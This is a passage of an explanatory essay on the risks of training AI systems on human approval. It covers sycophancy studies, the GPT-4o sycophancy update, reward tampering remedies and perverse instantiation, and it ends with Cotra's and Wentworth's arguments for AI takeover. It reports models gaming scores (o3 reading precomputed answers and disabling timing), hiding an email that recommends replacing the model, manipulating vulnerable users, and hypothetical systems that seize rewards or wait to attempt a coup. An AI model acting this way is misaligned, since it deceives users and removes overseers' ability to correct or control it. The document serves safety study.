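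In follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable. The results suggest that a model can also learn to identify these users from subtler clues, such as small differences in a user's first message, though sometimes less reliably. Paid evaluators are harder to target this way because a model usually has no information about which evaluator will read its answer.

### Filters and further safety training

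Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The second was a filter. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before they could become positive examples. The team tried several versions, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. For example, when the booking system failed for a user who wanted a festival pass but was worried about subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

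In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. In the other two settings, the filter often missed the manipulation.

Standard tests didn't reveal much either. On one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the original model scored 0.14, the therapy model trained entirely on vulnerable users scored 0.21, and the version trained with 2% vulnerable users scored 0.13. Adding safety data lowered the score to 0.06. That made the model look safer than the original, but it still gave harmful advice in the therapy setting.

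The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to reward harmful behaviour in certain situations, so the results don't measure how many real users would do so. They do show that a model can learn during training to identify such users, if they exist, and treat them differently. Williams and colleagues argue that it is plausible that a small minority of real users would behave this way, and that iterative training on real people in these situations could be unethical. They also tried optimising over conversations of up to ten steps, expecting more manipulation, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

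### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after that research appeared, OpenAI saw something similar with real users. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

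OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also found that memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

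OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive. Approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, and checking for approval a second time couldn't reveal a fault that people approved of.

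OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, objects that the company never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward and keep them only for assessment. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI later added a reward signal aimed at reducing sycophancy, which the GPT-5 system card describes.

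The episode is good evidence that training partly on user approval can go wrong in a product that then had 500 million weekly users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no measurements of their separate effects, and is the only source for what happened inside the company.

### How sycophantic are models in 2026?

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how long models hold a correct position against a persistent user. Another language model played a user who was confidently wrong and made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. A model "collapsed" when it stated the user's false claim as its own unconditional view. The test used 100 questions based on factual mistakes and 100 based on stereotypes.

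| Model | Factual mistakes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The factual figures include the 2–8% of questions on which the model didn't give the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88 of them. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are probably more relevant to ordinary use.

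When a model gave way and the researchers could read its written reasoning, the correct position was still there in 50–89% of the cases they analysed. In one conversation, DeepSeek's model wrongly told the user that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In its reasoning, the model had called agreeing a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Tang and colleagues conclude that these models give way to please the user, not because they have lost the correct answer.

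Companies' own tests can measure something different. Anthropic's automated audit, reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), checks for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77. A model could do well on this test and still give in when a user objects for the tenth time.

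It is tempting to blame all of this on training for approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, checked by testing 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. They separated two behaviours that researchers often count together:

- *Deferring to a claim in the question.* If the question comes with someone's opinion about the answer, the model shifts towards that opinion. Every model already did this after pre-training, before anyone had trained it on human judgements, and it gave a professor more weight than an unreliable source.
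- *Giving way in conversation.* The model answers correctly, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model drops its answer. Models that had only had pre-training mostly kept their answers. Every later version dropped them more often than the pre-trained model it came from, however firmly that model had held them.

Giving way therefore arises in post-training, as the usual explanation predicts. But some of the later versions had only been trained to copy example answers, and not yet on preferences. Rewarding approval therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for these models, which have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

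### When a model's own answers bias the record

A system can also distort the record of people's judgements without changing anyone's mind. In RLHF, evaluators often compare answers that the system wrote. Suppose its best answers also tend to promote a particular brand. Evaluators choose them because they are good, but the comparison records only which answer they chose, not why. The reward model may then learn to reward the promotion along with the quality, in which case training will increase both.

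Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated this with models they had deliberately trained to give better answers when those answers were biased. Optimising for people's apparent preferences amplified every bias they tried, from a harmless keyword to brand promotion and political propaganda. This happened even with independent reward models that didn't favour the keyword itself, because they still scored the better answers higher. When the biased answers were no better than the others, the effect disappeared. Existing remedies that reduced the bias mostly lowered quality too. It is still unknown whether ordinary training produces the same link between bias and quality.

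### Predictions that come true because someone reads them

Rewarding accuracy instead of approval doesn't remove the incentive to influence people. Suppose the city is about to adopt Plan A, and the official asks an oracle how much lead the tap water will contain in two years. If the oracle forecasts a dangerous level, she cancels the plan, the water stays clean and the forecast is wrong. If it forecasts a safe level, she goes ahead and the forecast is wrong again. An oracle rewarded for accuracy does best with an answer that is still true after she reads it, such as the correct high figure in wording so dull that she ignores it.

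*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the general problem that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases an answer may choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true. But people who ask about risks usually want a warning that leads them to prevent what it predicts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

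1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as the level of lead in two years.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, E, and it happens rarely, say once in 100 questions.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits, measures F and rewards the oracle for accuracy, for example with −(F − o)².

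The oracle's expected reward is then

−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²]

When an erasure happens, nobody has read o, so o can't affect F. The oracle can influence only the last term of the formula, which is zero when o = E[F | E]. Its best answer is therefore an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. It gains nothing by manipulating a reader, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which events can affect the reward, and finds that the state of the actual world is not among them.

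For the water question, the counterfactual oracle forecasts high lead levels, because that is what would happen without a warning. The official reads the forecast and cancels the plan. The forecast doesn't come true, but the oracle isn't penalized for that.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast was published, a company made 70% of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, it makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only published forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore forecast 10.5, which would raise the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody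 read the forecast, but not when people did.

### Where the counterfactual oracle fails

The design requires an automatic system that can score the answer without anyone reading it. Such a system can score an answer about a lead level or a company's profit, but the official has to read a water plan to judge it. This makes the design of little use for most of the tasks on which developers train AI systems with approval. The scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate, or the oracle could write an answer that manipulates the software instead of people.

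Learning is slow as well. If one answer in 100 is erased, the oracle learns only from that one, and each lead forecast takes two years to score. Erasures can also be harmful. The lead forecast can be scored only if the city goes ahead without the warning, and people then drink the water. The official can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which someone reads the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. That avoids real erasures, but presumably makes the answers depend on how accurate the model is.

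An answer can affect people even when the oracle has no incentive to manipulate them. For example, the oracle might correctly predict that a bank would be in mild difficulty if nobody read the forecast, but publishing the forecast could start a run on the bank. The run wouldn't increase the oracle's reward, and the oracle would have no incentive to prevent it.

When people have to read the answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest limiting the oracle to a short list that is safe to read. People can then reward it using their own judgement. For example, they could fund the research project it recommends alongside one chosen at random and compare the results. But its answers can still be self-fulfilling, and several oracles could each contribute a harmless part of a dangerous message.

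### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues instead keep the evaluator but separate what the system does from what she judges. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its current probabilities. It carries out one, she judges the other, and training uses only her judgment.

Suppose a system has two options. Doing its task deserves a score of 1. Tampering with the record deserves 0, but it adds 10 to the next score the system records. The system currently chooses each option half the time.

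| Action that receives the score | Average recorded score, ordinary training | Average recorded score, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In ordinary training, the system receives a score for the action it just took, so tampering gets the extra 10 points and scores higher than the task. With decoupled approval, the system tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so each action gets 5 extra points on average. The task then scores 1 point higher than tampering, which is the correct difference.

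The general proof follows the same steps. Let k be the action the system asks about, R(k) the evaluator's honest approval and c the amount that tampering adds. In the standard method, training adjusts the system in the direction ∇log π(k), which makes k more likely, in proportion to the recorded score. If c doesn't depend on k, the average adjustment is

E[(R(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[R(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

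The last term splits into a product because the system drew the two actions independently. The second factor in that product is always zero, because probabilities add up to 1 and making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The term therefore disappears, leaving the adjustment that honest approval would have produced.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the agent's score, so the agent can change its score by pushing the blocks.

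| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Scores the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding approval one step at a time, since the agent then had no reason to look for the blocks. Decoupling removed most of the remaining problem. The detector had worked almost perfectly on an agent it had not helped train, but the agent trained against it learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time.

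### Where decoupled approval fails

The proof holds only if tampering raises every score by the same amount. An action could raise only the score for actions like itself, which Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing". In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 points only when the system asks about tampering. If the system tampers a fraction p of the time, the average recorded score for tampering is 10p, compared with 1 for the task. Training then favours tampering if p is above 10% and discourages it if p is lower. Decoupling can therefore still help if this kind of tampering starts out rare.

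Persuasion often works this way. An answer that convinces the official that cheap chemicals are always safe raises her scores for plans that use them more than her scores for other plans. Answers in words are also a problem because an evaluator has to read a persuasive answer to judge it, and by then it may have persuaded her. An apple-collecting agent doesn't have this problem, because it can ask about an action without taking it.

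The method also assumes that honest approval is accurate. The official would give Plan A a 9 whether or not the city carried it out, so the method would not reveal the lead. Uesato and colleagues used a simulated evaluator that had learned from the true rewards, and they acknowledge that people may find it harder to judge actions they never see carried out.

Decoupling can also slow learning, because tampering still adds noise to the scores even though it favours neither action. In the first example, each score is 0 or 10 points too high at random. The system would have to ask about each action around 200 times to measure the 1-point difference to within about half a point. Without tampering, it would only have to ask about each action once. The apple-collecting agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far too many for human evaluators to score.

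Decoupled approval doesn't reward tampering, but it doesn't discourage it either unless the evaluator notices and rates it lower. For example, an agent that knocks a block out of place on its way to an apple isn't penalised for it if the evaluator doesn't notice. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining the method with a detector that penalises the tampering it finds, so that any tampering it misses still earns no reward.

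## Is winning approval in unintended ways a case of perverse instantiation?

An agent that raises its score by pushing blocks around instead of collecting apples misses the purpose of the score. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a more drastic version. Programmers give a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, the goal of making people smile. They expect it to tell jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile because that is more efficient.

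Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the system satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a group reading the book, compares it to the stories of King Midas and of genies who grant wishes. One participant in the group's discussion adds that genies often twist a wish on purpose, whereas Bostrom's system pursues exactly the goal it has and causes harm as a side effect.

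### Can better wording repair the goal?

The programmers could try to rule out the bad solution, and Bostrom follows several such attempts:

| Stated goal | Perverse way to satisfy it | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyse our facial muscles | A smile is only a sign of what the programmers wanted |
| Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles | Stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles | Banning one method leaves similar methods open |
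| Make us happy | Put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres | Naming the real aim doesn't help if its definition leaves out most of what people value |
| Maximise your future reward signal | Seize the signal and fix it at its maximum | A goal can be easy to program and still come apart from its purpose |

Bostrom also considers defining the goal by people's expressions of satisfaction or approval, and doesn't find that promising.

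In a 2014 commentary on the book for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, John Danaher explains why programmers keep missing cases. People have innate and learned filters that stop them from considering options far outside what they expect, and a superintelligent system may not have those filters. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, adds that even "maximise paperclips" leaves many details open, such as whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left to clip paper with it. He concludes that programmers can't specify all these details in advance, so a system would have to learn any complex goal.

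### What does approval in advance remove?

Approval is one way to learn such a goal, and it has an advantage over rewording the goal. A programmer has to think of facial paralysis in order to ban it, but an evaluator who sees the plan before anyone carries it out only has to recognise that it is terrible.

It matters that she judges the plan in advance. Someone with electrodes in her pleasure centres might give them the highest possible rating afterwards.

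Many published examples of systems gaming their goals would be obvious to an observer. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a system that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block, so it turned the block on end. Anyone watching would have refused to reward that. By contrast, the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball fooled the people watching it.

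Prior approval therefore removes every perverse instantiation that the evaluator can recognise, and leaves those whose harm is hidden from her.

Suppose a system can find 100 plans for satisfying a request. Sixty do what the evaluator wants, 39 are obviously perverse, and one is perverse in a way she can't see. If the system picks at random, it goes wrong 40% of the time. If she first rejects every plan she recognises as perverse and the system picks at random from the remaining 61, it goes wrong about 1.6% of the time. But if the hidden perverse plan looks best to her, a system that picks the plan she rates highest goes wrong every time.

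### Is the water plan a perverse instantiation?

The simplest way to cut the cost of treating the city's water is to stop treating it. That satisfies the request as literally as facial paralysis satisfies "make us smile". The official would reject this plan at once, but she approves Plan A, which also satisfies the request and violates her intentions.

Now suppose the official adds "without making anyone ill" to her request. Bostrom's second goal failed because its wording left a gap, but the wording here rules out Plan A, which makes people ill. The official still approves the plan because she can't tell that it breaks the new condition. Plan A is then a perverse instantiation of the criterion that training actually applies, which is a high score from the official, but not of her request.

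An answer that wins approval because people miss its harm is a perverse instantiation of the goal of winning approval, whether or not it also exploits a loophole in the request. Wording the request better can close the loophole, but it doesn't help people see the harm.

The term fits less well if the system has no information about the pipes either. A conscientious engineer without that information could propose the same plan, and most people would call that a mistake. Plan A would still qualify on a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, which doesn't require the system to know that it is violating anyone's intentions.

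### How does a training signal differ from a goal?

In Bostrom's examples, programmers write a goal and the system pursues it. Approval is only a training signal, and the next section discusses what, if anything, the system ends up pursuing. A system trained on the official's scores might aim for high scores or for good water plans, or it might have habits that don't amount to a goal.

Petersen reports that Bostrom largely merges the two in the case of reinforcement learning, because he takes the reward signal to be, in effect, the final goal. For example, if a paperclip maker earns reward when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, it may learn to point the camera at photographs of paperclips. Training on a signal can produce this result, but it can also produce others.

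Winning approval in unintended ways can count as perverse instantiation even if the AI system has no goal of winning approval, because training can reinforce an answer that meets the approval criterion but defeats its purpose. However, Bostrom describes a system that recognizes this conflict and proceeds anyway, and that description doesn't automatically apply to a system trained on approval.

The scale is also different. Bostrom discusses perverse instantiation as one of several "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction and so leave no second chance. The lead in the water would be a disaster for the city, but the city could replace the chemical, compensate people and check the pipes next time. Getting from the water plan to Bostrom's conclusion requires further assumptions about the system's power and goals.

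### Does "unintended" only mean "unexpected"?

Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, objects that Bostrom's idea depends on a vague notion of intention. He argues that some of the examples are just badly specified goals. "Make us smile" doesn't specify what counts as a smile, whether the number, length or intensity of smiles matters, or who "us" refers to. If a vegetarian asks for a sandwich without mentioning their diet and gets one with ham and cheese, Wolf-Brenner questions whether this violates their intentions, and he doesn't think we should blame the sandwich-maker.

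His other argument concerns goals that are perfectly clear. People use AI largely because it finds solutions they haven't thought of. Even a simulated mouse with three possible actions has 88,572 sequences of up to ten actions, and nobody can have intended each of them. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers surprised the researchers by learning to surf on boxes over the hiders' walls.

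In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a famous move, number 37, that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Its designers didn't intend the move, so if every unintended means is perverse, move 37 was perverse. Wolf-Brenner considers it contradictory to search for a solution while already intending a particular one, and suggests that people may be confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated".

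He is right that surprise can't be the test. A better test, based on true value, is whether the evaluator would endorse the answer by her own standards if she knew everything about it. AlphaGo's designers would endorse move 37 because they wanted to win by the rules and it helped them do that. The official would not endorse Plan A. Whether the researchers would endorse the box-surfing depends on whether they wanted inventive strategies or realistic physics, and they could have wanted both.

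By this test, an answer can also be perverse without anyone being to blame. The ham sandwich is a bad answer for a vegetarian even if the person who made it did nothing wrong. But the test depends on what people intend, and people whose ratings vary as much as those in PRISM and PluriHarms may have no settled standard for some answers. In those cases, nothing determines whether the answer is perverse.

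### Don't language models already understand what people mean?

Thorstad, drawing on work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that dramatic errors in a goal are easy to imagine if programmers have to write it as a simple formula, but that language models understand morality and instructions well. For example, today's chatbots don't respond to a request for cheerfulness by proposing facial paralysis.

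Thorstad tests the point on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test drugs on them. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this one aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

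Bostrom anticipated the objection that an AI would understand what its programmers meant. He wrote that it "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that its final goal would be to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, made the same argument by analogy. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraception.

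In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett gives a more careful version of the objection. He accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values. But he distinguishes between an instruction that fails to capture what you want and a system that isn't motivated to follow the instruction. He thinks MIRI expected both problems to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first is easier than MIRI had thought. GPT-4 usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say. It can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, so developers could use its judgements to specify a goal.

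This is a fair point against Bostrom's examples, in which the goal comes from a few lines of code. Rubrics and AI judges already use models' understanding in roughly this way. But when the goal is approval, a judge that is about as good as an average person would approve Plan A, just as the official did. The judge might understand that nobody wants lead in the water and still not recognise that the new chemical will put it there.

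Even if the system that wrote the plan had that information, understanding the official's intention wouldn't change her score, and training rewards the system based on that score.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett goes further and argues that GPT-4's good behaviour is more plausibly a sign of alignment that generalises well than of mere understanding. He doesn't think this immediately shows that systems smarter than people will be easy to align.

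### What have recent models done?

Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is evidence about what a model writes when asked about a bad plan, but a model may act differently. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports its own tests in which models cheated even though they could describe undesirable behaviour and disavow cheating.

In one test, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring software had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled part of the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

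METR also added instructions to another task and ran each wording 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

There is evidence on the other side. METR detected cheating by an early version of o3 in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, though it may have missed some. Cheating was over 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there. On some tasks, o3 consistently classified its cheating as following the user's intention, so at least some of these cases may be ordinary misreadings. METR adds that a model might treat the tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

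*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns against reading beliefs and intentions into such results. The answer "no" from o3 shows that the model can classify the plan correctly when asked, but not that it made that judgement while writing the code or meant to deceive anyone. This weaker reading is still enough to answer the objection, because a model's ability to recognise what people want need not govern what it does.

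*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested a wider range of models in eight settings. It counted an action as gaming if the action scored well but developers or users didn't intend it. In one setting, which involves approval directly, a customer service model has to send each customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured whether the model left out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones. In another setting, a model sorts a user's email and might hide a message that recommends replacing the model with a better assistant.

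All the leading models gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings, with Grok 4 doing so most often and two Claude models least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found gaming rates 32% to 170% higher afterwards. Part of this rise may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to game them. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness reduced gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it, a more encouraging result than METR's. The leading models date from 2025, and some of the settings are deliberately artificial.

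The 2026 models that gave in to a persistent user in Tang and colleagues' test are a milder example, because their written reasoning often still contained the correct answer.

The objection works against the crude misreadings in Bostrom's examples, but models that understand their instructions have still gamed their scores. Thorstad also argues that no known case comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require. METR describes the cheating it saw as relatively benign.

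Most of METR's cases were also easy to recognise. They got past automatic scoring software, but o3 often explained its trick openly, and a programmer who read the code would have rejected it. METR warns that a developer who penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also gives the model a reason to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Prior approval of water plans has the same effect, because the official's low scores discourage the plans she can see through, while Plan A still gets a 9.

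## Could training on approval lead to an AI takeover?

Plan A poisons people, but the city stays in charge of its own waterworks and can repair the damage. Some researchers think that training on approval could end in an AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control to AI systems. This could happen in three ways:

- *Seizing the reward.* The system aims for high scores and takes control of whatever produces them, including the people who give them.
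- *Approved disempowerment.* People approve a plan and carry it out, and its hidden effect is that they can no longer take back control.
- *Other goals.* Training on flawed approval gives the system goals that nobody chose, and it pursues them once people can no longer stop it.

Suppose the city's AI system proposes replacing the manual controls at the waterworks with software that only the system can run. This saves money, so the official approves it, and within a few years nobody in the city can work the pumps by hand. This is approved disempowerment, and it can happen even if the system does not seek power. If the system then used its position to set its own scores permanently to 10, it would be seizing the reward. If it cut off water to whole districts because training had given it a drive to keep the pressure readings steady, it would be pursuing another goal.

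### Cotra's three assumptions

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher now at METR, argues in detail that this kind of training could lead to an AI takeover. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex by a method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Alex learns to do many kinds of difficult computer work, from programming to business advice. Its rewards come partly from people's judgements and partly from automatic measures, such as how fast its code runs.

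Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold:

1. *Racing forward.* Companies train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
2. *Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far.* With larger models and harder tasks, but no new training strategy, this method eventually produces models that can advance science and technology on their own.
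3. *Naive safety effort.* Companies work hard to make models behave well in everyday situations, but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra considers the second assumption plausible enough to be worth examining. She adopts the other two to find out what would happen without special precautions, and doesn't claim that they are true. So the argument doesn't give an overall probability of takeover. For example, if each assumption had an independent 50% chance of holding, and takeover had a 60% chance when all three held, the probability of takeover by this path would be 7.5%. But the assumptions probably aren't independent. Cotra points out that if companies race, the least cautious of them may make only a naive safety effort.

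### Playing the training game

The argument's first inference is that Alex would understand its own situation very well. Cotra calls this situational awareness and says it comes in degrees. A character in a video game has none, a dog knows it is less likely to be scolded if it steals food when nobody is looking, and a student may know how a professor's politics affect grading.

She expects Alex to know at least as much about its evaluators as the student knows about the professor. Each score gives Alex some information about what people notice, believe and care about. Magma would also want Alex to do AI research, which requires understanding in detail how developers train models like Alex.

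Her second inference is that Alex would sometimes score lower by being completely honest. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by keeping quiet about the Earth moving around the Sun. Modern evaluators presumably have mistaken beliefs too. Alex could also score better by seeming more hard-working than it is, or by making a supply chain cheaper day to day but at risk of a rare, severe breakdown.

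Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". The model makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators, including on safety, but knowingly disregards what they want whenever that gets it more reward.

Suppose the water official scores 1,000 answers from an honest system and 1,000 from a gaming system, both responding to the same questions. She judges the answers to 990 questions correctly, and both systems earn 7 on each. She makes a mistake on the other ten, where the honest system earns 4 and the gaming system earns 9. The honest system then averages 6.97 and the gaming system 7.02. Better evaluation can shrink this gap. If the official corrects her mistakes on five of the ten questions, the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.025 points. It disappears only when she corrects all ten, and even then the honest system only ties with the gaming system.

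Cotra considers six simple safety measures, including more thoughtful evaluators, clearer instructions and penalties for bad behaviour that people discover. She expects them to remove most everyday problems, such as abusive language or the deletion of a customer's code. But she thinks they would change which behaviour earns the most reward without removing the incentive to game the reward. With more thoughtful evaluators, for instance, Alex would have to find the mistakes that thoughtful people make.

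None of this is a takeover, and Cotra acknowledges that students, consultants and politicians also shade the truth for the people who judge them. But she argues that training has not produced a policy of plain honesty, and that whatever policy it has produced will later operate with much higher stakes.

### From the laboratory to the outside world

Magma next puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. The copies improve computer chips and AI software, which lets Magma run more and better copies, and progress speeds up until people can't follow it. Cotra compares Magma's human researchers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on crude signs such as rising profits.

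In the laboratory, Alex's best way to earn reward was to do mostly what people wanted. Once it is powerful enough, it can earn more by taking control of its rewards, since people who remain in charge will sometimes give it less than the maximum. What it would have to control depends on what it counts as reward:

- If it is a number in a data centre, Alex could seize the data centre and edit the number.
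- If it is the act of entering a high score, Alex could force people to enter one.
- If it is people's belief that Alex is doing well, Alex could control everything they see.

Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalising well in this case, by applying its skill at earning reward to a new situation. She therefore doesn't expect the risk to shrink as models get better at generalising.

Alex may not care about reward at all. Training could have given it a mixture of other motives, much as evolution gave people desires for friendship, money and prestige. Cotra expects a takeover in this case too, because most motives are easier to satisfy when no one can switch Alex off or retrain it.

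Alex might sincerely want to help people. But acting on that motive naively would have lost it reward in training, so a helpful Alex that survived training unchanged must also have played the training game. It would behave the same in the laboratory as an Alex with quite different aims, and evaluators who looked only at behaviour could not tell the two apart.

Magma might also catch a failed attempt and punish it. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 points to Alex, a failed attempt loses it 100 points, and waiting leaves its score unchanged. Alex then does better by trying whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If Magma raises the penalty to 900 points, the threshold rises to 90%.

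The larger penalty prevents every attempt with less than a 90% chance of success, which helps as long as people can keep the odds below that. But it also prevents the clumsy early attempts that would have warned them, which is why Cotra says that penalties select for patience. No penalty applies after a successful coup, because Magma no longer controls the rewards.

She doesn't expect events to follow this story, because she thinks companies are more likely to improve models gradually while people are using them. She also says she isn't confident even in her conditional claim.

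### Why would a slightly wrong rating be lethal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes a stronger claim in his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. People who rate answers make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns those errors. Yudkowsky says that if the system then maximises the ratings perfectly, it will kill the people who gave them.

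One reader of *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* gives an example of such an error. Most people will say there is no limit to what society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, because any other answer sounds heartless. A system that took this literally would spend everything on the first child.

In the dialogue, Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. He would expect to lose some value where the model is wrong and keep the rest. John Wentworth replies that people's ratings are spectacularly wrong in some situations, and that a powerful system would seek out those situations. This is over-optimisation again, but by a system strong enough to create situations where the ratings are wrong.

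Wentworth expects a capable system to have separate, accurate concepts of human happiness and of the process that produces ratings. Whenever aiming at happiness and aiming at ratings would lead to different actions in training, aiming at ratings gets more reward, so he expects training to favour that aim. A system with that aim might lock its raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or fill the ratings database with thumbs up.

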